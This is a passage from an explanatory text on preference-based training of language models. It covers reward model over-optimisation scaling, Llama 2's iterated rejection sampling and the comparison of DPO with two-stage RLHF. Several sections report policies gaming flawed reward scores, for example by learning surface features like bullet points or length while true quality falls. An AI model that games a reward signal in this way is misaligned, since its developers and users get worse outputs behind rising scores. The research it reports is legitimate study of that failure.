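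For best-of-n, the gain peaks where the slope α − 2βd is zero, at d = α/(2β), and its value there is α²/(4β). For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4, and the gain is 1 standard deviation of the gold score. By the relation between n and KL given earlier, this corresponds to keeping the best of about 147 outputs.

| Outputs drawn | KL divergence | d | Gain in gold score |
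|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these numbers, 16 draws already give 90% of the largest possible gain, so stopping too early loses little of it. Continuing too long loses more, and by about 24 million draws the whole gain would be gone.

The first term, αd, is close to the earlier expression for one round of selection, i × ρ × σ. Between 2 and 1,000 draws, the selection strength i is about 1.3 times d, so α is roughly 1.3ρσ. An α of 1 corresponds to a reward model that picks the better of two ordinary outputs about 78% of the time. Gao and colleagues attribute the new second term, −βd², mainly to outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep giving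 higher scores to longer answers well after the extra length stops helping. Ordinary random error can't explain the decline, because in the normal model it only makes the gain smaller.

For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1). Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a safe KL limit for one method is a poor guide to a safe limit for the other. The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted gold score against the smaller reward model's score. Stiennon and colleagues had found something similar with human raters, who judged summaries from the two methods to be about equally good when the average reward was the same.

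Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the decline was gentler. More comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation because it began with better outputs, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence as a smaller policy's.

The KL penalty kept the policy closer to its starting point, but at any given distance from that point, the gold score was no higher with the penalty than without it. Developers could have got the same result by stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues warned that this finding might depend on their training settings.

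They also used the formula to estimate what repeated rounds could add. Suppose developers cover the distance d in k equal steps and train a new reward model before each one, and suppose α and β stay the same. Each step gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)). Adding the steps together gives

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Fresh reward models therefore add βd log k, or about 1.4βd for four rounds. The term αd does not change, so new rounds would reduce the harm from unfamiliar outputs but not the loss from ordinary noise. The researchers calculated this but did not test it. Meta's Llama 2 later went through five such rounds with human raters.

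The gold model was a convenient but sometimes poor substitute for a person. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 draws, the selected answer was a sponge. With 100, it was a tornado, which scored far higher than the sponge on the small reward model and far lower on the gold model. With 30,000, it was a pothole that lets water in and damages vehicles. The gold model scored this above the sponge, so the experiment counted it as an improvement, although most people would disagree. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their method could not measure the gap between what a rater chooses and what people want.

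### What newer studies found

The 2020 and 2022 experiments used models that are now small and old, but the rise and fall has appeared in many other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these results well, with another language model's judgements standing in for true quality. Leaving out the reward model therefore doesn't prevent over-optimisation. (Whether a separate reward model has other advantages is the subject of a 2025 experiment on this same summarisation task.)

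The pattern also appears when an AI judge scores answers against a written list of criteria. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a policy trained on medical questions improved for about 240 steps, reaching 31.2% on a separate test of quality. By step 600, its score on that test had fallen below 31.2%, while its training score had risen to 72%. In a science version, the quality score fell 22 points from its peak.

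How much optimisation is safe should depend on how many comparisons the reward model has learned from, but Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for this. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The log M part comes from the limited number of outputs that raters compare. M comparisons involve at most 2M different outputs, and in a simplified model where qualities are independent, the comparisons give no information about any other output. The best a policy can do is choose the best of those 2M, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws is at most about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the mean. The K part similarly limits how far a policy can improve without moving further from its starting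 point. Once K exceeds roughly log M, further optimisation can't use any more information from the raters and risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score followed √log M closely, even when simulated noise made about a third of the choices wrong. Returns diminish quickly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases √log M by only 40%. The theory's independence assumption is hard to accept literally, because the purpose of a reward model is to judge outputs that nobody has compared, so the curve may fit for some other reason. Aouad and colleagues also found each peak by checking the gold score, which developers working with human raters can't do cheaply. They selected among or reweighted existing outputs and did not train a policy.

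*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that too much training on any flawed score eventually lowers quality. It also reports that retraining the reward model on new feedback slows over-optimisation, with smaller gains in each round. The first claim is too strong, since a score can be wrong without changing the ranking. Wahi describes a 2025 analysis of selection methods in which quality could rise steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on how the score's errors related to quality. Quality often rises and then falls, but developers can't assume that their own system will follow this pattern or that they will recognise the peak.

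### Two reward models with the same accuracy

Developers could try to avoid the problem by choosing a good reward model in advance. They compare reward models on benchmarks, which are collections of answer pairs where people have marked the better answer, and usually measure how often each model picks the marked answer.

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, tested two that write out their reasons before choosing, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. Their accuracy was almost identical:

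| Benchmark | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| RewardBench2 | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% |

The researchers then used each one to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but with RRM-32B the policy's average score on a set of outside tests fell sharply. With Qwen3-14B the average rose, because large gains in general conversation outweighed smaller losses in mathematics, science, coding and following instructions.

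The likely explanation is that RRM-32B more often chose the right answer for a bad reason. In one example from Lai and colleagues, a user has frozen during a presentation. One reply is sympathetic and ends with a bulleted list of advice, and the other is cold. A reward model that gives bullet points high scores will correctly choose the sympathetic reply, but a policy trained on its scores can then learn to add bullet points and stop being sympathetic. On HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices came with reasons that did not match a reference explanation, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. The gap was similar on the other benchmarks.

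Across the reward models in the study, ordinary accuracy correlated only weakly with how well the trained policies did (0.22 to 0.38). When Lai and colleagues counted a choice as correct only if the reason was also sound, the correlations were 0.92 to 0.96. These figures come from a small set of reward models, including ones the researchers had trained to give better reasons. Another AI model, Gemini 3 Pro, both wrote the reference explanations and judged whether the reward models' reasons matched them. A reward model's written reason may also not be what determined its choice.

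Training for accuracy alone could make the reasons worse. On HelpSteer3, such training raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct choices with unsound reasons rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. Rewarding the model only when both its choice and its reason were right raised accuracy to 76.3% and reduced the share of unsound reasons to 29.2%. A policy trained with this reward model averaged 61.7 on the outside tests, compared with 59.4 for a policy trained with the accuracy-only reward model and 53.9 before any preference training.

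## Llama 2: five rounds of preference training

In 2023 Meta used preference-based training to build Llama 2-Chat, a general chatbot with a broader job than OpenAI's summarisers. Meta repeated the process, producing five successive versions of the model. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes these rounds in unusual detail, including what went wrong.

Meta first collected 27,540 demonstrations. Its researchers then compared 180 human-written answers with answers from a model trained to imitate such demonstrations. The model's answers were often about as good, so Meta stopped collecting demonstrations and put more effort into comparisons, eventually gathering more than 1.4 million.

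### One round

For each comparison, a rater wrote a prompt and two variants of the model answered it, using different sampling settings to make the answers less alike. The rater chose the better answer and marked it as significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better. Raters judged helpfulness and safety in separate tasks, and for safety they wrote prompts meant to provoke harmful answers.

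Raters who judge answers to their own prompts may favour answers that agree with them. Lambert mentions the open question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, of whether someone else should therefore judge the answers.

Meta then trained two new reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, on the comparisons collected so far and on public datasets. Each reward model started from a copy of the chat model, so that it had the same background knowledge. A reward model with less knowledge might give high scores to invented facts.

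Next, the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, generated a set of answers to each prompt, and the reward model scored them. The researchers fine-tuned the large model on the highest-scoring answer to each prompt, a use of best-of-n that Meta calls rejection sampling. They also trained the smaller Llama 2-Chat models on these answers.

The first four versions used only rejection sampling. For the last, Meta added proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with a KL penalty. In rejection sampling, every answer in a round comes from the policy as it was at the start of the round. PPO updates the policy after each batch of answers, so later answers come from the updated policy.

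Before each new round, Meta collected comparisons of answers from the latest version of the model to keep the reward model accurate. The comparisons arrived in 14 weekly batches. Over time, raters marked many more pairs as negligibly different and fewer as significantly different. Such close pairs are hard to learn from. The final helpfulness reward model agreed with raters on 80.7% of the pairs they had marked as significantly different, but on only 54.7% of those marked as negligibly different.

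Meta collected more comparisons as the rounds went on, from 5,561 in the first batch to 249,356 in the last. It also asked raters to start with simple prompts and move on to harder ones. The model can fail in more ways on harder prompts, which should make good and bad answers easier to tell apart.

### What selection can gain

To see how much they could gain by choosing among more answers, Touvron and colleagues drew between 1 and 100 answers to each training prompt. They plotted the highest and median reward scores, averaged over all the prompts. As the number of answers grows, the median stays flat because it describes a typical answer, but the maximum keeps rising. The gap between the two curves is the most that a round of rejection sampling could add to a typical answer's score, if the model learned to match its own best answers every time.

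If the scores follow a normal distribution, the gap is the selection strength i multiplied by the standard deviation of the scores. The gap is 1.54 standard deviations for 10 answers and 2.51 for 100, so sampling ten times as many answers increases the possible gain by only 63%.

The plot shows possible gains in reward score, only part of which would be gains in quality. The reward model agreed with raters on 63.2% of all pairs in Meta's helpfulness test set. If the raters' choices were always right, this would correspond to a correlation of about 0.40 between score and quality, and keeping the best of 10 answers would raise quality by 0.62 spreads instead of 1.54. This estimate is probably too low if quality means what raters prefer on average, because some of the disagreement came from raters' inconsistency.

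The gap also depends on how much the answers vary. Developers can partly control this through temperature, a setting that makes the model's choice of words more or less random. At a temperature of 1, the model uses its own probabilities unchanged. Preference-based training changed which temperature worked best, so Meta had to keep adjusting it. For a preference-trained version, the best temperature for generating 10 to 100 answers was 1.2 to 1.3.

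Training made answers to the same factual question, such as what a country's capital is, nearly identical even at higher temperatures, while poems continued to vary. This repetition does little harm unless the repeated answer is wrong, in which case later rounds have few correct answers to select from.

### The version that got worse at rhyming

Up to version 3, each new version trained only on answers from the version before it. Version 3 was better overall, but when the researchers read its poems, they found it was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines.

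From then on, Touvron and colleagues also included the best-scoring answers from all earlier versions. They report that this fixed the problem and considerably improved performance, but give no figures.

Meta did not establish why version 3 had lost the ability to rhyme. One plausible reason is that each new version was trained from the base model, so it could learn earlier versions' skills only from the selected answers. If few prompts asked for rhymes, or if the reward model gave little weight to them, some of the selected poems would have rhymed badly and the next version would have learned to imitate them. Including answers from older versions could restore examples of the lost skill, but it would not help much with a skill that the reward model scores inaccurately, because the same kind of model also selects the older answers.

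The ratchet in Llama 2 therefore held the average score in place, but not every ability that contributed to it.

### Checks against drift

A rising reward score can hide over-optimisation, so Meta used several other checks. The researchers trained a more general reward model on public datasets and checked whether its scores diverged from the main model's. They asked both people and GPT-4, a stronger model from OpenAI, to compare Llama 2-Chat's answers with ChatGPT's. They also included answers from the old and new versions in the next batch of comparisons, so that raters' choices would show whether the new version was worse.

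| Judge | Comparison | Result for Llama 2-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's reward models | With ChatGPT | Over 50% wins on helpfulness and safety after version 3 |
| GPT-4 | With ChatGPT | Over 60% wins for the latest version |
| Human raters | With ChatGPT | 36% wins, 31.5% ties, 32.5% losses |
| General reward model | With the main reward model's scores | No divergence seen; no figures given |
| Raters in the next batch | With the previous version | No figures given |

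As the researchers expected, GPT-4 favoured Llama 2-Chat less strongly than Meta's own reward models did. People favoured it by a smaller margin still, choosing it 53% of the time when ties were left out. The human test used a different set of about 4,000 prompts, with no coding or reasoning tasks, so the figures are not directly comparable. The human result also depended on the setup, as Llama 2-Chat's win rate rose from 36% to 44% when the researchers removed the general instructions they had given ChatGPT.

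These checks make it unlikely that Llama 2-Chat merely learned to exploit its reward models. The evidence that each round helped is weaker, because the figures for successive versions come from AI judges. The general reward model was also not fully independent of the main reward models, since some of their training data came from public datasets too.

Human judges, too, can share the raters' tastes. Touvron and colleagues noticed that on some factual questions, both chatbots answered correctly and people chose Llama 2-Chat for its style.

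### Can raters judge better than they write?

Touvron and colleagues suggest that preference-based training let the model write better than the people who trained it, and they propose that the superior writing of language models is "fundamentally driven by RLHF". They argue that a model trained on demonstrations learns the bad ones too and can at best match the most skilled writers, but that people compare answers more consistently than they write them and can recognise an answer better than their own.

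Meta's own evidence supports a weaker claim. It shows that low-scoring answers gradually disappeared during training. This could make a model as good as its best demonstrators on every attempt, but to surpass them it would have to produce answers better than any of theirs. The scores also came from a reward model, and later versions of the chat model were trained to raise such scores. In Meta's check of 180 examples, a model trained only by imitation already gave answers that were often as good as the human ones.

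The two studies that Touvron and colleagues cite do not settle the matter either, because both tested ChatGPT as a finished product and so cannot separate the effect of RLHF from that of the rest of its training. In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) found that ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate than crowd workers at labelling tweets and news articles, a task closer to judging than to writing. Huang, Kwak and An (2023) did study writing in *Is ChatGPT better than Human Annotators?*, asking people to assess ChatGPT's explanations of implicit hate speech alongside human-written ones.

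Meta did not run a direct test, which would ask raters to write their own answers and have other raters compare these with answers from an imitator and from a preference-trained model. As with the Reddit summaries, a fair test would also spend as much on demonstrations as on comparisons.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had earlier compared its model's replies with those of professional writers. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) hired the writers to compose examples of good conversations between a person and an assistant. They removed the writer's last reply from each conversation, had their model generate 17 replacements, and used the one that their reward model ranked in the middle. Crowd workers preferred it to the writer's reply 56% of the time. When the replacement came from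 a version trained only to be helpful, they preferred it 51% of the time.

The writers and raters were different people, and Bai and colleagues thought that many of the writers' questions were easy. Some of the model's mistakes were also hard to see. When asked about the origin of the word "gaol", the model gave a fluent answer with subtle errors that most readers would miss without checking. Bai and colleagues warn that training no longer penalises errors properly once they become this subtle.

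In a later study, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked AI models and people with graduate training in creative writing to write short passages in the style of award-winning authors. The trained writers then judged one another's passages and the models' passages without knowing which were which. When the models received only instructions and examples, the trained writers preferred the AI's writing only about a quarter of the time, while general readers slightly preferred it.

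The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT on each author's complete works. Experts now preferred the AI's writing 58% of the time, and general readers 70%. So experts can prefer a model's writing to that of their peers, but here their preference changed because the model imitated better writers. ChatGPT had already gone through RLHF, so the study doesn't show that imitation alone would have been enough. But it shows that the skill of hired annotators need not limit imitation, since developers can choose better demonstrations.

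Judging and writing may also be related skills. Bai and colleagues expected good writers to be better judges, so they selected crowd workers mainly by reading samples of their conversations. The workers still agreed with the researchers on only about 63% of comparisons. If both groups were equally accurate and made independent errors, each would have been right about 75% of the time. Selecting raters by their writing does not contradict Meta's argument, because good writers might judge better than poor writers even if both judge better than they write.

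### Weekly updates and starting over

Bai and colleagues also tested whether fresh comparisons help. Their reward models were less reliable at high scores, probably because the training data contained few answers that good. For about five weeks, they had crowd workers talk to newly trained models, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained new reward models and policies roughly once a week. They used several versions at once to keep the answers varied.

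A controlled test compared two models, each trained on about 44,000 comparisons. One learned only from comparisons of the initial model's answers. The other learned from comparisons split equally among the initial model's answers, answers selected by best-of-n, and answers from the weekly updated models. Crowd workers clearly preferred the model trained on the mixture. Both models had the same number of comparisons, so the improvement came from which answers raters had compared. The test does not separate the benefit of weekly updates from that of best-of-n, and the crowd workers may have become better raters during the project.

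As with Llama 2, better answers were harder to tell apart. The final reward model agreed with crowd workers on 74% of pairs from the initial model, 70% from best-of-n and 67% from the updated models.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) compared ways of running repeated rounds, using a small policy of 410 million parameters and a larger reward model in place of human raters. Over four rounds, training each round's reward model on all the comparisons so far worked better than using only the newest ones, partly because this provided four times as many comparisons by the fourth round.

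The most reliable approach was to start each round from the original SFT model. When the researchers instead continued from the previous round's policy, it could not recover from over-optimisation, and its average true score was no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting again keeps some of the progress, because the new reward model has learned from every earlier round, but it limits how far the policy can move. Even with the best methods, gains shrank after three rounds and a little over-optimisation remained after four.

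Anthropic had pooled its comparisons and started training afresh. Meta did the same, though it started each version from the base model. The simulation supports both decisions, but it is much smaller than either project, and its simulated rater's preferences never changed.

### How developers collect preferences now

Meta kept the basic procedure for its next models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds, with 10 to 30 answers per prompt for rejection sampling. Meta replaced PPO with DPO, which needed less computing power and performed better. It trained the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far, but used only the latest batches for DPO. It also discarded pairs of answers that raters had judged similar and made the prompts harder as the model improved.

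After picking the better of two answers, raters could now also edit it or tell the model how to improve it, which produced a third answer ranked above the other two. This combines judging with demonstration, since the rater improves an existing answer instead of writing one from scratch.

Models now generated most of Meta's fine-tuning data, and the data from early rounds contained too many emojis, exclamation marks and apologies. The developers wrote rules to remove or rebalance them. Each round trained on answers from earlier versions, so these patterns could otherwise have spread.

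AI raters also helped to select the data. Earlier versions of Llama 3 scored coding answers for correctness and style, and Meta at first kept only the answers with full marks. Performance on outside tests fell, mainly because this removed too many of the hardest problems. Meta then revised answers to hard problems until they passed. Even accurate scores can therefore make a model worse if selection changes which tasks it practises.

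Buying human comparisons remains slow and expensive. According to Lambert, a typical contract lasts six weeks, with data arriving weekly, and a smaller one costs about $500,000. Developers often throw away much of the early data because its quality is poor, and hope to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. For specialised work such as mathematics or coding, they have to book raters weeks ahead. Some companies also collect choices from their users. The image generator Midjourney offers several pictures for each request, and Lambert reports that such companies train on the user's selections.

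AI raters are much cheaper than human raters. In 2023, Gilardi and colleagues paid less than $0.003 per label for ChatGPT, about a thirtieth of the price of crowd workers. But a general-purpose AI rater may not judge answers the way a developer wants. When Touvron and colleagues asked GPT-4 to choose between answers in their helpfulness test set, it agreed with the human raters 58.6% of the time, compared with 63.2% for their reward model.

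Lambert reports that many teams new to RLHF now use AI feedback or existing reward models instead of collecting human comparisons. Developers still pay people to write prompts and work on tasks that are difficult for current models. As of 2026, the balance between human and AI preferences used to train the latest models is not publicly known.

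## Why training a reward model first works better: a controlled test

DPO is simpler than RLHF and takes less compute because it doesn't train a separate reward model. But when researchers compare the two on the same data, RLHF usually produces the better policy. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) tried to find out why.

The result is puzzling because a reward model can't contain any information about raters' preferences that wasn't already in their choices. This follows from the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which says that processing data can lose information about its source but never add any. The new outputs that the policy produces during training add no information about the raters either, if only the reward model judges them. Developers also usually build the reward model from a copy of the same network as the policy,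 so it has no obvious advantage in learning.

Training is offline when it uses a fixed set of comparisons and online when it uses outputs that the current policy produces. Ordinary DPO is offline, while two-stage training, which fits a reward model first, is online.

### When both methods give the same policy

Direct training treats the policy as its own reward model. Leaving aside the reference model for a moment, the score of an output y is the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives it:

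r(x, y) = log π(y | x)

Training adjusts the policy until these scores predict the raters' choices as well as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula.

Two-stage training first fits a separate score r̂ to the same choices. It then looks for the policy that maximises the average of r̂ plus the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its outputs are. The solution is

π(y | x) = exp(r̂(x, y)) / Z(x)

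where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose raters choose output A over output B 75% of the time. The reward model will score A higher than B by log 3, or 1.10 points, and the second stage will make A three times as likely as B. Direct training produces the same ratio in one step, because its scores predict a 75% preference exactly when A is three times as likely as B.

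Swamy and colleagues prove that this agreement always holds when the reward model and the policy can express the same scoring functions and training finds the exact optimum in each case. Call the directly trained policy π̂. The best-fitting reward model must then be r̂ = log π̂, since both methods choose the best fit to the same data from the same set of functions. Putting this score into the formula for the second stage gives exp(log π̂) = π̂. This holds for any number of comparisons, regardless of how well they cover the possible outputs.

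With a reference model π₀, the policy's implied score becomes β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]. The two methods still agree, as long as the network can represent the ideal policy.

### The experiment

Swamy and colleagues tested whether the methods give the same results in practice, using the Reddit summaries that OpenAI had used in 2020. They trained Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 93,000 of the original human comparisons. The policy and the reward model started from the same SFT model, and the reward model had one extra layer to produce a score.

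They also used DPO with the same settings to train the policy in both methods, so that a difference between training algorithms could not explain the result. In direct training, DPO trained the policy on the human comparisons. In two-stage training, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the policy to prefer the top summary to the bottom one.

GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model than the GPT-4 that Meta used, judged the summaries of 600 test posts. The win rate for two-stage training was 10 to 12 percentage points higher than for direct training, and the gap stayed about the same when the researchers used only a fraction of the comparisons. They had tuned direct training carefully, and its scores were well above those in earlier work, so a weak baseline probably doesn't explain the gap.

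The number of training steps did not explain the gap either, since both methods took the same number. The researchers also took a policy already trained with DPO, ranked its own summaries with a reward model fitted to the same human comparisons, and ran another round of DPO on these rankings. This improved the policy and worked better than a second pass over the original comparisons. The extra round also improved a measure that combined fit to the original data with closeness to the reference model. That measure did not involve GPT-4o, so a quirk of the AI judge cannot fully explain the improvement.

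### Five other explanations

One possibility is that a policy learns more from its own outputs than from someone else's. Tang and colleagues concluded this in a 2024 study, which *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) summarises. They found that offline policies were better at telling which of two answers people preferred, but online policies wrote better answers. Larger models did not remove the difference. Swamy and colleagues object that this leaves the mechanism unexplained. Their reward model had learned only from the old comparisons, and in principle one could compute the best policy for it without drawing any samples.

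The objection about information applies only when no one judges the new outputs. In the repeated rounds that Meta and Anthropic ran, people compared outputs from the latest models, and those comparisons provided new information. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) explains mathematically why learning from the current policy's outputs helps, based on how well the data cover the outputs that matter. In its experiments, on-policy DPO improved steadily and beat the off-policy version.

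Direct training may also be poor at keeping the policy close to the reference model. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes to the gap, but earlier researchers added an explicit KL penalty to DPO without fully closing it. Some methods with no reference model also do well. In the Reddit experiment, both methods used the same form of regularisation.

The researchers nearly tripled the number of posts for which the policy wrote summaries, and the win rate barely changed. This suggests that two-stage training doesn't work better just because the policy's own summaries make the optimiser's problem easier. Extra data can make an answer easier to find without adding information, just as filling in more squares makes a sudoku easier even though the given numbers already fix the solution. If the summaries helped in this way, more of them should have helped more.

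A fourth explanation is that reward models can make better use of varied data. The original comparisons came from many policies, so the researchers built a narrower dataset where the SFT model wrote every summary and GPT-4o chose the winners. An extra round with a reward model still improved a policy that had been through direct training. But when both methods started from the SFT model, they now did about equally well.

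Swamy and colleagues found the second result unsurprising, because the reward model was only relabelling the same kind of summaries that GPT-4o had already judged. But it suggests that part of the original gap was due to where the summaries came from. If a reward model's only advantage were being easier to learn, we would expect two-stage training to do better here too.

The last rival explanation is that reward models score unfamiliar outputs more accurately than policies do. The researchers compared three scorers: a separate reward model, a policy's log-probabilities, and the score implied by DPO with its reference model. The separate reward model was the most accurate and the DPO score the least accurate, even on familiar summaries. The order was the same when the researchers used each scorer to pick the best of many new summaries. Greater accuracy on unfamiliar outputs is therefore part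 of a more general advantage, which still needs an explanation.

### Why a reward model may be easier to learn

Swamy and colleagues propose that a good reward model is simpler than a good policy, and so takes fewer comparisons to learn. In their example of a maze, a reward model only has to check that a route reaches the exit without passing through a wall, while a policy has to know which way to turn at every point.

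A language model faces a similar problem because it writes one token at a time. Before it writes the first word of a summary, it has to allow for all the ways the summary could continue. If s is the text so far and a is a possible next token, the value of choosing a is

Q(s, a) = log Σ exp(r(y))

where the sum runs over every complete output y that begins with s followed by a. The reward model only has to learn r, the score of a finished summary. The policy has to learn Q, which depends on r for an enormous number of possible summaries.

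Computing a score from a policy only requires adding up the log-probabilities of the tokens, but finding a policy from a score takes reinforcement learning or some other search. Direct training has to learn the policy, the more complicated function, from the raters' choices, while two-stage training learns the simpler scoring function from those choices and then uses computation to find the policy.

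In textbook learning theory, the number of examples needed to choose reliably among N candidate functions grows with log N. If there are a billion possible policies but only a thousand simple reward models, choosing a reward model takes about a third as many examples as choosing a policy directly. Each reward model has its own best policy, so two-stage training considers only a thousand of the billion policies. Swamy and colleagues prove that two-stage training finds the policy among those thousand that best fits the raters' choices, provided the second stage is exact and the network can express the functions involved.

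The researchers point out a gap in this argument. If the reward model and the policy use the same network, they can express equally many functions, so neither has the advantage of fewer candidates. The explanation works only if training tends to find simple functions first and needs less data to find them. Neural networks often seem to behave this way, but experts disagree about why.

### The analogy with P versus NP

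The idea that checking is easier than producing has a famous counterpart in computer science. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time.

Finding a Hamiltonian cycle, a round trip on a map of towns and roads that visits each town exactly once, is an NP problem. With 20 towns, checking a proposed trip takes about 20 steps, but there can be 60 quadrillion possible trips. Cleverer methods avoid trying them all, but no known method runs in polynomial time on every map. If P and NP are different, as most computer scientists believe, no such method exists.

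For summaries, the comparison with P and NP is only an analogy. P and NP concern how computing time grows in the worst case, whereas Swamy and colleagues are explaining how much data a network needs. Also, a Hamiltonian cycle can be checked with an exact rule, but a reward model has to learn what makes a good summary from inconsistent human choices. Even a proof that P and NP differ would show only that some problems are harder to solve than to check, not that summarising is one of them.

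The researchers varied the size of the reward model to look for evidence about summarising itself. A reward model much smaller than the policy was almost as good at choosing the best of several summaries as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one was no better. This fits the idea that judging summaries is fairly simple. But the size of a network is only a rough guide to the complexity of what it has learned, and Gao and colleagues had found that larger reward models withstand heavy optimisation better.

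### Two tests designed to remove the gap

If two-stage training works better because judging is simpler than producing, it should lose its advantage on tasks where judging is not simpler. Swamy and colleagues designed two such tasks.

In the first, the model wrote two-word summaries. With so little text to plan, writing a summary should be about as easy as judging one. There were no human comparisons for this task, so GPT-4o wrote the training summaries, chose between them and judged the final results. After direct training, an extra round with a reward model raised the win rate by at most about 1 point.

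The second test made judging harder. The researchers replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, which scores a summary higher the more words it shares, in the same order, with a reference summary. A reward model would need the reference for every post to score summaries exactly, and a policy that had the references could just copy them. The extra round with a reward model gave no improvement. A second pass of direct training raised the score slightly, so the policy had not already reached the highest possible score.

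The hypothesis predicts both results, but the formula for one round of selection, i × ρ × σ, gives another possible explanation. Two-word summaries of the same post may be so alike that σ, the spread in quality, is close to zero. A reward model that doesn't know the reference summary may have a low ρ, the correlation between its scores and the true ones. In either case, choosing the best and worst of 25 summaries would gain little, whether or not judging is simpler than producing. A stronger test would report σ and ρ and keep them similar across tasks.

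The unchanging gap across data sizes is also weak evidence. The hypothesis predicts that direct training should catch up with unlimited comparisons, but it did not start to catch up in the experiment. The researchers suggest that the dataset was still far too small. This is plausible, but it means that their hypothesis could accommodate either a constant gap or a shrinking one.

Swamy and colleagues were nevertheless unusually careful to rule out other explanations. The study's main weakness is that it covers only one primary task, with fairly small models and an AI judge, and doesn't directly measure how complex the reward models and policies are. The researchers say only that they found less evidence against their own explanation than against the others.

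### A rival account based on wording

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents the strongest challenge to the explanation that DPO's implied scores are less accurate than a separate reward model's because the DPO policy must also produce good outputs. It argues that a policy can learn to judge outputs without learning to produce good ones.

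They prove that a policy's implied scores can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one even if the policy becomes at most exp(δ/β) times as likely to produce a correct answer, where δ is the required lead in score. If this factor is 10 and a correct answer starts with a probability of one in a billion, its probability rises to at most one in 100 million. This is possible because DPO scores depend on how much an answer's probability has changed relative to the reference model, so a very unlikely answer can have a high score.

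Razin and colleagues tested this on Hamiltonian cycles with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. After training on pairs of correct and incorrect cycles, the policy's implied scores were higher for the correct cycle in 99.3% of new pairs, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model. Yet the policy produced no correct cycles, even for the graphs it had trained on.

The researchers argue that implied scores do worse because they depend too much on exact wording. A separate reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole answer, which tends to be similar for answers with similar meanings. An implied score is calculated from the probabilities of particular tokens, so raising it for one answer can lower it for a paraphrase. In a simple test, the researchers trained both kinds of scorer to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed.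 Both were perfect on the original wording. On paraphrases, the separate reward model was still perfect, but the implied scores were right only about 2% of the time.

With ordinary chat data, the difference was smaller and depended on the test:

| Test after training on chat comparisons | Separate reward model | Policy's implied score |
|---|---|---|
| New answers of the same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
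| Paraphrased or translated answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

These results undermine Swamy and colleagues' argument that implied scores are less accurate because learning to produce is difficult, but they do not refute the main hypothesis. Razin and colleagues accept that a difference between judging and producing may still explain why two-stage training gives better policies. But they suggest that sensitivity to wording could also make DPO's policies worse, and the Reddit experiment cannot separate these two causes.

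### When direct training should win

Another explanation is that DPO optimises the wrong objective. Zhang and Ranganath (2025) prove in *Preference learning made easy* that lowering the DPO loss does not necessarily raise the win rate. A policy can get better at ranking the pairs in a fixed dataset while becoming more likely to write bad answers that are not in the dataset. RLHF without a KL penalty optimises a form of win rate directly, but in their experiments such methods did worse than expected from the theory because they were hard to optimise. How well the optimisation went affected the results more than most other design choices.

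Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, dropped the assumption that both networks can express what they need to learn. They worked out which method would win with unlimited data:

| Can the reward model express the true reward? | Can the policy network express the best policy? | Better method |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Equal |
| Yes | No | Two-stage, or equal |
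| No | Yes | Direct, or equal |
| No | No | Depends on the case |

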